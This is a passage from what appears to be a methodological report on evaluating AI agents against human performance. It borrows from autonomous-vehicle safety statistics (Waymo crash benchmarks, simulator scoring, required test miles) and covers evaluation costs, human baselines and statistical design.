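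The unit can also mislead. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A fleet operator counts its own vehicles, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Dividing the number of US police-reported crashes by mileage instead would make an equally safe fleet look nearly 80% worse than human drivers. Headlines can also confuse crashes with injuries. Waymo's latest figures include 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, but *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) describes these as 841 injuries avoided.

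A firm that compares an agent's live work with its staff's records needs the same kind of matching. If it sends simple refund requests to the agent and difficult ones to staff, the agent's lower error rate may only reflect the easier work. The firm should compare error rates within each type of request, then give each type the same weight in the agent's average as in the staff's. It should also expect the logs to contain every failed action by the agent but few of the mistakes that staff noticed and fixed themselves.

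Road researchers can't ask thousands of ordinary drivers to repeat Waymo's trips, so they have to reconstruct the comparison from records. A controlled evaluation of agents avoids most of this difficulty, because people and agents can do the same tasks and be scored by the same grader.

### What the Waymo comparisons found

Kusano and colleagues studied 7.1 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The injury rate implies only about four injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 20, so the 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from about 49% to 95%. Waymo (2023) first announced an 85% reduction for the same miles, and one extra crash would be enough to explain the change to 80%.

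The same research group later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's newest figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, have the same pattern. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted from human driving. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

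Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police records. In a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re led with Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues counted claims by other people for damage or injury over 25.3 million driverless miles and compared the rates with those of human drivers in the same zip codes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the results as nine claims for property damage and two for injury, which were 88% and 92% below the human rates. Those reductions imply about 75 and 25 claims for human drivers over the same distance. Chance would very rarely produce only two injury claims if the true average were 25. Claims data also miss crashes that drivers settle privately.

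Kusano and their co-authors all worked for Waymo, and Waymo also took part in the insurance study. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They included doubtful cases, which raises the automated cars' crash rate. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

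| Study | Driverless miles | Event | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Police-reported crash | 2.1 | 4.68 | −55% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Injury crash | 0.6 | 2.80 | −80% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Property damage claim | 0.36 | About 3.0 | −88% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Injury claim | 0.08 | About 1.0 | −92% |
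| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury crash | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human claim rates in the table follow from the reported reductions. In all four sources, Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the streets where they operate, but how much less depends on some debatable choices. Even the independent study relies on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions.

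In San Francisco, the comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the area the benchmark covers. In their independent study, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate there was only 35% below that of human drivers. Their human benchmark for 2022 covered the whole urban area and was 2.55 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. Kusano and colleagues used a benchmark of 5.86 for the same year, covering only San Francisco County. Against that figure, the Waymo rate from the independent study would be 73% lower. The county is probably the better match for a fleet that drives mainly in the city.

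A crash injures fewer people when one of the cars is empty, which makes it harder to compare injury figures for automated cars and human drivers. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Across all operators of automated cars, Jang's study of crash types found injuries in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. When the automated car had someone in it, the share was 44%, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Occupancy can't explain why airbags inflate less often in crashes involving Waymo's cars, since a Waymo's airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

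Jang also found that towing is a poor sign of severity. Only the automated car was towed in 791 of the reported crashes, and the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Operators often collect a car because it can't resume driving by itself, even when the damage is slight. Handovers to a supervisor could mislead an agent evaluator in the same way. An agent may have to hand over every case where a web page fails to load, while an employee would try again later.

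Operators supply the crash descriptions, and this affected Jang's results too. A language model used the descriptions to classify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. An agent's summary of its own work can mislead in the same way.

### The average driver and the careful driver

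All of these comparisons use the average for human drivers, including drunk, distracted and reckless ones. That average is the right reference for estimating how many crashes a robotaxi fleet would prevent if it replaced ordinary traffic, but it is a low standard for deciding whether a car drives well. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate and warn that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a fleet "safe".

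In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo objected to comparing a system only with drivers at their worst and said it wanted a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver". Researchers have since tried several stricter benchmarks. In the insurance study, Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which usually have better safety features. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

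An automated taxi service could also be compared with professional drivers, but there is little public data on them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used records from Uber and other ride-hail driving in San Francisco, and found that automated cars with a human supervisor crashed about as often as the human drivers. Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles for that comparison, too few to conclude much about severe crashes.

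Waymo's strictest reference is a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the developing conflict. Engineers can put this model and the automated system into the same simulated emergency and see whether each avoids the crash. They can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems, includes guidance with a numerical model of a competent and careful driver. In one version of the model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach their full force of 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, this driver would need about 42 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. If another car cuts in so closely that the modelled driver could not avoid a collision, the regulation doesn't require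 the automated system to avoid it either.

Agent evaluators can choose between the same two kinds of reference. If they compare an agent with a firm's own staff, the comparison should cover the staff's ordinary work, including what they do when tired at the end of the week. A claim that an agent does a job competently requires a comparison with people who know the work, have enough time and follow the rules. Evaluators can recruit such people and observe them directly, whereas road researchers have to model them. A numerical model like the UN's would be hard to write for most office work, because the UN's model covers only a few narrow situations and nobody has measured the equivalent of a braking delay for reading a contract.

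### Scores that combine progress with safety

In simulation, a single drive can get a score that reflects both how far the car got and what it did on the way. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public leaderboard whose original rules multiply the two:

driving score = share of the route completed × product of the infraction penalties

Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6, and each red light the car runs by 0.7. A car that completes its route but hits another vehicle and runs two red lights scores 1 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.29, or 29 out of 100. A car that stops safely after 60% of the route scores higher, at 60.

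Multiplying can reward a car for stopping partway through a long route. A car that has driven 80% of the way without a fault has a score of 80. If it finishes the route but runs one red light, its score falls to 70. The penalties are also too mild to rule anything out. A car that completes two routes and hits one pedestrian still averages 75.

NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short driving plans against recorded data, uses stricter gates. Its original formula is:

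score = no at-fault collision × stays on the drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The first two terms are gates, so a plan that drives into another road user or off the drivable area scores zero, however fast and comfortable it is. The terms in brackets can offset one another, so a plan that makes only 60% of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores (3 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.83.

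Safety gates transfer well to language agents, and the blocking criteria in FrontierCode already work this way. For a customer-service agent, the gates might check whether it paid the wrong person or revealed someone else's data, with tone and completeness scored as weighted qualities. The evaluator should use gates only for faults that good work elsewhere can't make up for. Failing a gate gives a score of zero, which doesn't distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that emptied an account, so the report should count gate failures separately.

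### Replayed and interactive tests

Recorded drives are easy to reuse and contain real traffic, but the other road users in a recording can't respond to the system under test. Suppose a human driver in the recording passed a parked van at a steady speed with another car close behind. In the replay, the automated car brakes for a pedestrian who might step out. The car behind keeps to its recorded path and hits the automated car, and the test counts a crash, although a real driver would probably have braked too.

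Replay can also hide faults. In the simplest version, the evaluator shows the system each recorded moment in turn and compares its proposed steering with the human driver's. If the system steers slightly to the left each time, the next recorded moment puts it back in the middle of the lane. On a real road, it would drift towards oncoming traffic and into situations that the recording doesn't include.

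The same thing happens with recorded conversations. Suppose a support employee once asked a customer for an order number, and the customer gave it. If an agent under test first asks whether the parcel arrived damaged, the replay still answers with the order number, and the agent may look confused because of the test. Checking only whether the agent's next message resembles the employee's has the opposite problem, because the agent never has to deal with the effects of what it said. Giving the agent working tools and a simulated customer that can respond to it avoids both problems, provided the simulated customer behaves like a real one.

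Recordings are still useful as starting points for simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counted actual collisions from 6.1 million miles of automated driving in Phoenix and simulated "what if" collisions that might have happened if the human driver had not taken over. Similarly, when a supervisor stops an agent, an evaluator could copy the environment at that moment and let the agent continue in the copy.

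Researchers at the University of Michigan have built a test that combines fixed scenarios with traffic that reacts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The first stage resembles a driving-licence test and covers 14 competencies, such as responding to a car that cuts in. Each competency has between 33 and 99 cases, and each case runs three times. The system fails the whole competency if there is a collision in any run.

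Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies. Its collision rates are more informative than this count because they show how much the failures differed. The system failed both the unprotected left turn, where it collided in 2.6% of runs, and the test in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, where it collided in 79%.

In the second stage, the car drives laps through simulated traffic whose drivers respond to it and occasionally make dangerous moves. At natural frequencies, almost every lap would pass without incident, so the simulator makes dangerous moves more common and then corrects for having done so. This is importance sampling:

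estimated crash rate = average of (crash × natural probability / test probability)

In this formula, a crash counts as 1 and no crash as 0. If a dangerous move happens once in 100,000 chances on real roads but once in 10 in the test, a crash that follows it counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the simulator, reports that the method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

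After about 3,500 laps in a simulator, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 miles for people. They had first confirmed that the simulator's human drivers crashed at nearly the real rate, 2.93 times per million miles compared with 3.00. The thousandfold gap is rough because the test counted impacts below 5 mph, which the human crash data may leave out. The test also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, which ruled out perception errors, so its real performance could be worse. The result does not apply to Waymo, which uses different software.

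The interactive stage also exposed faults that the fixed scenarios had not been designed to catch. At one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes tried to move around an entering car and got stuck, but only when the two cars were in particular positions. The researchers reported the fault, and the developers fixed it.

Language-agent evaluators can copy this two-stage design, with a fixed set of basic tasks followed by long sessions in a working environment where customers change their minds and tools sometimes fail. The basic tasks should include ordinary cases. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan et al., 2025) cites a finding that over 90% of automated-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Importance sampling is harder to copy because it needs the natural frequency of each difficult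 event, which a firm can estimate for late deliveries but probably not for a customer who gives a convincing false identity.

### How many clean runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose a severe failure has probability r on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of r or more with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs enough clean runs to bring this probability down to 5%:

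(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when r is small, ln(1 − r) is about −r. In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation applied it to the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. Showing with the same confidence that an agent fails severely in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a severe failure.

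A clean record over a short distance is weak evidence of safety. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. The human drivers in that study had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over 50 million miles. Even over 271 million miles, it would be expected to have only about six involvements, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

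The required number of runs rises with each failure:

| Severe failures seen | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of runs beforehand. An evaluator who plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure and then continues to 4,700 gives the agent a second chance to pass. Under that procedure, an agent with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 runs would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

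Showing that an agent is slightly safer than people takes far more evidence than showing that it is much safer. If the agent's true failure rate is 20% below a known human rate, the evaluator needs as many runs as would produce about 54 human failures just to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference. For a human failure rate of one in 1,000, that is 54,000 runs. For road deaths, the same test takes about 5 billion miles of driving. Waymo could show a difference in injury crashes much sooner because injuries are more common than deaths and the reduction was large.

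The calculation is valid only if the runs resemble the agent's future work and the grader detects the failures. Repeating 30 tasks 100 times each gives 3,000 runs, but if one kind of customer request in 1,000 always causes a disaster, those 30 tasks will probably not include it. If the grader catches only half of the failures, 3,000 runs with no detected failures rule out a rate of one in 500, not one in 1,000.

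Jang's insurance study points out that each software release can abruptly change the risk of an automated car, whereas the risk from human drivers changes slowly. Waymo combines miles from all its releases, which shows how safe the service has been but is weaker evidence about the newest version. Likewise, an agent's 3,000 clean runs come from one model and scaffold. After a major update, the evaluator should treat them as background evidence and rerun at least the riskiest tasks.

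Concentrating on those tasks can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose 1% of requests involve large payments, and severe failures can happen only in those. A severe failure rate below one in 10 on large payments then guarantees an overall rate below one in 1,000, and showing this takes about 30 clean runs instead of 3,000. This reduction depends on the other 99% of requests being unable to go badly wrong. Permissions that stop the agent from moving money or deleting records in those requests would support this assumption better than the evaluator's intuition.

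Minor failures are common enough to measure quickly, but a drop in them may not mean a similar drop in severe ones. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 96% for vehicles meeting at intersections and 48% for front-to-rear crashes, so a test made up mostly of one type would have predicted the other badly. Similarly, an agent that makes fewer formatting errors than its predecessor could still make more wrong payments.

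### What office work lacks

Human drivers and robotaxis can be compared per mile, because a mile in a given district is roughly the same exposure to risk for both, but office work has no such unit. Suppose an agent and an employee each process 1,000 insurance claims and pay five wrongly. The employee takes 500 hours and the agent takes 50. They are equally reliable per claim, but the agent makes ten times as many errors per hour. Errors per claim is the sensible measure when the amount of work is fixed. When a job mixes claims, emails and spreadsheets, there is no obvious way to add up the exposure, and which of the two looks safer could depend on the unit chosen.

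A firm can get around this for one narrow type of work by measuring its rate per case instead of per mile. The resulting rate doesn't extend to other work, just as Waymo's record on city streets doesn't establish how its cars would do on freeways.

Firms also don't routinely record their staff's errors. Teoh and colleagues had police reports of about 900,000 crash involvements by human drivers, so the human rate has almost no random error and nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the automated fleet. A firm would have to audit past cases to get its benchmark. If an audit of 3,000 cases found three severe errors, the 95% interval for the staff's error rate would run from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. Depending on where the true rate fell within that range, the same agent could be much safer or much more dangerous than the staff. Having people attempt the tasks afresh would be even more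 expensive than an audit.

Language-model agents also have no agreed equivalent of a crash. A collision is a physical event that both parties usually notice at once, while a wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed for months or never matter. Evaluators therefore have to define severe failures for each kind of work, preferably by the size of the loss and how hard it is to reverse. Waymo counts crashes with a serious injury "or worse", because a count of serious injuries alone would fall if those injuries became deaths. For the same reason, an evaluator who counts losses above $1,000 should include the catastrophic ones.

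To compare people and agents, evaluators could look for events like the inflation of an airbag, which happens without anyone deciding whether to report the crash. Some office systems leave traces when something has gone wrong, such as a reversed payment, a database restored from backup or a code change that developers undid. A firm can count these for staff and agents alike. It would have to check that managers don't reverse the agent's work more readily than a colleague's, because that would distort the comparison in the same way as the towing of robotaxis.

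## What evaluations cost and how to spend a fixed budget

An evaluator must divide a budget among writing tasks, paying people to attempt them, running agents, grading the results and checking for faults. The best split depends heavily on how long the tasks take people. Running an agent on a task often costs a few dollars, while timing people on the same task can cost thousands.

### What each part costs

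Tasks have a market price because AI companies also buy them for training. Barber and Denain gathered prices in early 2026 from people who build or buy them. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a few complex software tasks cost around $20,000. The environment can cost extra. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000, though one copy may support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive rights, which a private test set needs, multiply the price by four or five. Careful test tasks can cost more than typical training tasks. At $100 an hour, the 40 hours of work behind each FrontierCode task would cost $4,000.

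*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt tasks. One of the METR paper's authors said in a 2025 reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the human baselines cost over $150,000. That is at least $59 an hour if it covers all 2,529 hours of attempts in the paper. A small baseline can be much cheaper. The 14 human attempts that Srivastava and colleagues collected for AppSci-Bench would cost about $5,600 at $100 an hour if each took the full four hours.

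The cost of agent runs varies most. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) added costs for suites in which agents train models or replicate research. *Video2World* (2026) gives newer figures for a suite in which agents build interactive simulations from videos.

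| Suite | One pass covers | Cost of one pass | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 50 tasks | $22 median, $180 maximum | March 2026 |
| GAIA | 165 questions | $140 median, $2,829 maximum | March 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | 50 tasks | $163 median, $1,600 maximum | March 2026 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 with o1-preview | April 2026 |
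| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | About $8,000 with o1, before grading | April 2026 |
| Video2World | 222 videos | About $3,100 with Claude Fable 5.1, $1,300 with GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 |

Evaluators pay these costs again for every new agent. *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that a team improving its own agent may pay them dozens of times, because it reruns the suite after each change to the prompt, scaffold or model. In that study, one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software tasks that involve images, cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model.

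Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) noted that many coding benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, allows far more. A single run on one of its largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

Grading by a program costs almost nothing, but grading by a model can cost more than the run. A PaperBench run costs about $400 per paper, and grading it costs $66 with the default judge or would cost about $830 with the stronger o1. For simpler work, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) reported in August that a model could play the customer and grade 108 conversations for $0.17 in total. It estimated that two human graders would cost $1,080 at $20 an hour, and that experts would cost $5,400 at $100 an hour.

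The cheapest part of an audit is having a model first check the tasks for faults. In May 2026, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) put the cost of this check at about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a 500-task suite. People still have to confirm the faults and review suspicious runs. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The extra time goes to repairing broken software and tasks, restarting runs and reviewing possible cheating.

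### How human costs grow with task length

Failed attempts cost money without providing a completion time. The expected cost of timing people on one task is:

cost = successful times needed × hourly pay × [hours per success + hours per failure × (1 − p) / p]

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. If half succeed, the evaluator pays for one failed attempt per success on average. Collecting completion times from three successful attempts at an eight-hour task, at $100 an hour, then costs 3 × $100 × (8 + 8) = $4,800, assuming that failed attempts also take eight hours. The table gives costs for other task lengths and success rates.

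| Task length | Half succeed | A quarter succeed | Half succeed, failures stop a quarter of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $600 | $1,200 | $375 |
| 8 hours | $4,800 | $9,600 | $3,000 |
| 40 hours | $24,000 | $48,000 | $15,000 |
| 160 hours | $96,000 | $192,000 | $60,000 |

Letting people stop early saves money but gives the evaluator less information about how long they would have taken to finish the task. Failures are less wasteful if the evaluator wants a human success rate instead of a time, because every attempt counts toward the rate. The $4,800 buys six attempts on average.

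These costs help explain why METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite and estimated the other 26. The previous suite had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16%. Timing three successful attempts at each of the 26 estimated tasks would cost about $125,000 at the rates above. The actual cost would probably be higher, because some of the tasks take much longer than eight hours and people often fail them.

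Recruitment is another obstacle, besides money. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs. Yet the longest tasks matter most for the strongest agents. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

A human attempt at a task can cost far more than an agent's run. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one MirrorCode program almost perfectly for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and $100 an hour, that would cost $8,000 to $68,000, or roughly 30 to 270 times as much as the agent's run.

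### More tasks or more runs

Suppose an evaluator draws T tasks at random from a large pool and runs the agent K times on each. Milletarì and Kundu describe this as sampling at two levels, since chance affects both which tasks the evaluator draws and how each run turns out. The variance of the average score is:

variance = between-task variance / T + within-task variance / (T × K)

Between-task variance measures how much the agent's success rate differs across tasks, and within-task variance measures how much single runs vary on the same task.

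GPT-5's results on tasks near its time horizon give rough values for the between-task and within-task variance. If the agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, the between-task variance is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.167 and the within-task variance is (0 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.083. The table shows three ways to use 240 runs.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average |
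|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 7.7 points |
| 60 | 4 | 5.6 points |
| 240 | 1 | 3.2 points |

Within-task variance adds the same amount in all three designs, because it depends only on the total number of runs. Adding tasks reduces the contribution from between-task variance. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same result for automatically generated variants of a coding task, where one run on each new variant gives the most precise average. However, 240 variants of 30 tasks give less information than 240 different tasks, because variants of a task the agent can't do will mostly fail together.

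Given this result, evaluators should be wary of repeating a whole suite just to get a more precise average. Hugging Face calculates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to $320,000, and calls the eight-run version statistically credible. With the variances above, going from one run to eight on the same tasks would reduce the standard error by only 16%.

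Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring reliability. They also help when the claim concerns only the tasks in the suite, because variance between tasks then doesn't contribute to the standard error. Each of the three designs would have a standard error of 1.9 points for its own tasks. When two agents are compared on the same tasks, part of the between-task variance cancels, because tasks that are hard for both agents lower both scores.

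Results from small suites can be especially noisy. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a study with four tasks, 53.9% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was between repeated runs of the same configuration. In 42% of task-configuration pairs, the agent finished some runs but not others. With so few tasks, running each configuration only once would often rank the wrong one first.

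An evaluator rarely knows the two variances beforehand. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) notes that using them to allocate a live evaluation's budget requires a pilot or past results. The pilot needs at least two runs per task, because one run can't show whether the agent failed by chance or would always fail. It should also cover every kind of task. With three-quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks, the study could settle more comparisons between agents if it included at least one task from each software project.

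### When every new task needs a human baseline

The 240-task design becomes much more expensive than the other two if people must be timed on every task. At $10 a run, the agent runs cost $2,400 in all three designs. At $4,800 per task, the human baselines cost $144,000 for 30 tasks, $288,000 for 60 and $1,152,000 for 240.

For a fixed budget, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest variance is:

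best K = √[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]

For a task that costs $1,000 to write, the formula gives about 7 runs if the task needs no human baseline and about 17 if it needs one that costs $4,800. The table shows what an evaluator could do with $150,000 in each case.

| Runs per task | Tasks without a baseline | Standard error | Tasks with a baseline | Standard error |
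|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 4.1 points | 25 | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 144 | 3.6 points | 25 | 8.7 points |
| 8 | 138 | 3.6 points | 25 | 8.4 points |
| 16 | 129 | 3.7 points | 25 | 8.3 points |

If the budget also has to cover human baselines, it pays for 25 tasks whether the agent runs once or 16 times on each. Repeating runs is therefore sensible, but most of the gain comes from the first few repeats. Paying for baselines more than doubles the standard error of the agent's score because it leaves money for fewer tasks.

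Testing more agents on the suite lowers the best number of repeats, because each repeat then costs more. With ten agents at $10 a run, the formula gives about five runs per task, close to the six METR uses. With one agent at $250 a run, it gives three or four.

When agent runs are the main expense, an evaluator who only needs a ranking can drop some tasks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that earlier agents had solved in 30% to 70% of attempts, which reduced the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and mostly preserved the rankings. The subset predicted absolute scores much less well than rankings, particularly for new scaffolds. Choosing tasks by agents' results would also bias any comparison with people.

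### Cheaper substitutes for new human attempts

An expert can estimate a task's length in far less time than people need to complete it, but estimates are noisy and can share a bias. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that METR's estimate for one task relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts that tester's figure but worries about the incentive. Dropping all the estimated tasks barely changed the contributor's 2025 forecast, perhaps because agents almost never solved those tasks at the time. Agents now solve many long tasks, so this result is less reassuring than it was.

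To check whether the time estimates share a bias, an evaluator can time people on a random sample of the estimated tasks and calculate the typical ratio of measured to estimated time. With the noise METR found in estimates and human times, one successful completion of each of ten tasks would give a 95% interval from the ratio divided by about 2.2 to the ratio multiplied by about 2.2. For eight-hour tasks, those ten completions cost about $16,000. Spending $48,000 on one completion of each of 30 tasks would reduce the factor to 1.6, while spending it on three completions of each of the original ten would reduce it only to 2.0. Either way, the check can't cover tasks that none of the people finish, because they yield no measured time.

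An evaluator who uses existing work records doesn't have to pay for new attempts, but the records often describe people who already knew the job. Their times can be far too short for newcomers, as Kwa and colleagues found. Records may also leave out abandoned work. To estimate times for newcomers, an evaluator could have a few of them attempt jobs chosen at random from the records and compare their times with the recorded ones, separately for short and long jobs.

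Records of public projects often show what people achieved but not how long it took. METR (2026) faced this problem in July when it compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Answers from two frequent contributors implied that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. A model's estimates from the contest records were roughly the same. METR then estimated the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, and got $0 to $3,000 for the agents it tested.

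METR warns that the true human cost could be much higher or lower. An error that affects all human costs equally would probably leave the order of the agents unchanged, but could change the dollar figures considerably. Asking a sample of contributors to log their hours on new attempts, including failed ones, would test the cost estimate better than asking more people to recall their hours.

Competitions provide thousands of human results for free. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a site where teams compete to build the best predictive model. It compares each agent's submission with the contest's final leaderboard to determine whether the submission would have won a medal. The best agent, using o1-preview, would have won one in 16.9% of attempts. Running the agents is still expensive, because OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository recommends at least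 three runs per contest, which take up to 5,400 GPU-hours in total.

A Kaggle rank doesn't show how an agent compares with a typical professional. *AgentGA* (2026) points out that leaderboards mix serious competitors with casual entrants and partly automated solutions, and that the mix differs between contests. Medal thresholds also depend on the number of teams, with bronze requiring a top 40% finish in a contest with fewer than 250 teams but a top 10% finish in one with at least 1,000. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences in score. In one contest described in *MLE-World* (2026), raising accuracy from 0.964 to 0.990 moves a submission from the 6th percentile to the 47th.

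The conditions also differ from those of the original contests. Agents had 24 hours per contest and often used newer technology than the human competitors had. Kaggle often keeps its test data private, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets for many contests from the public training data. They checked that each contest's example submission scored similarly on the old and new sets, but example submissions are usually crude, so running some of the competitors' published solutions on the new sets would be a better check. An evaluator could also pay a few professionals to enter randomly chosen contests with current software and the agents' time limit, then see where they would have ranked.

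Asking language models how long people would take costs even less, but the results have the weakest link to human performance. *WeirdML Time Horizons* had four models predict how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on 17 machine-learning tasks, without timing people on any of them. The predictions sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author's own estimates for three of the tasks were about a third of the models' for the lowest score and an eighth for the highest.

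Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 37.7 hours based on the models' predictions, with a 95% interval of 21.6 to 62.4 hours. Adjusting to the author's estimates would lower this to between 5 and 13 hours, below that interval. The doubling time changed less, from 4.8 to 5.7 months. Timing people on a few randomly chosen tasks would show which estimates are closer. Saving each person's work at intervals would give times for several scores from one attempt, and could show whether the models overestimate the times for high scores more than for low ones.

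If the claim needs a direct comparison with people, measuring them on a random subset of tasks is usually the best compromise. With the same $150,000, an evaluator could write 80 tasks, run the agent eight times on each and buy human baselines for 13. The agent's score would have a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 8.4 if all the tasks had baselines. The human average would be less precise because it comes from only 13 tasks. The subset has to be random because skipping the tasks with the most expensive baselines would also exclude many of the hardest.

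The agent's results on all 80 tasks can make the human average more precise. If people and the agent find the same tasks hard, the evaluator can use the agent's scores to correct for a subset that happens to be unusually easy or hard. In the standard approximation, the adjusted human average is as precise as one from this many tasks:

effective number of tasks = 1 / [(1 − r²) / n + r² / N]

Here n is the number of tasks with human results, N is the total number of tasks, and r is the correlation between human and agent scores across tasks. Srivastava and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.81, which would make an estimate from 13 measured tasks about as precise as one from 29. That is probably too optimistic for most baselines, because their study had only seven tasks and its human participants could use the same model as the agent. With a correlation of 0.5, the 13 tasks would be equivalent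 to about 16.

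## Deciding whether an agent has matched people

"Human level" can mean at least five things, and an agent may reach one of them while falling far short of another. The evaluator has to decide what a close result would show before asking whether human and agent scores are close enough.

### Five claims behind "human level"

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
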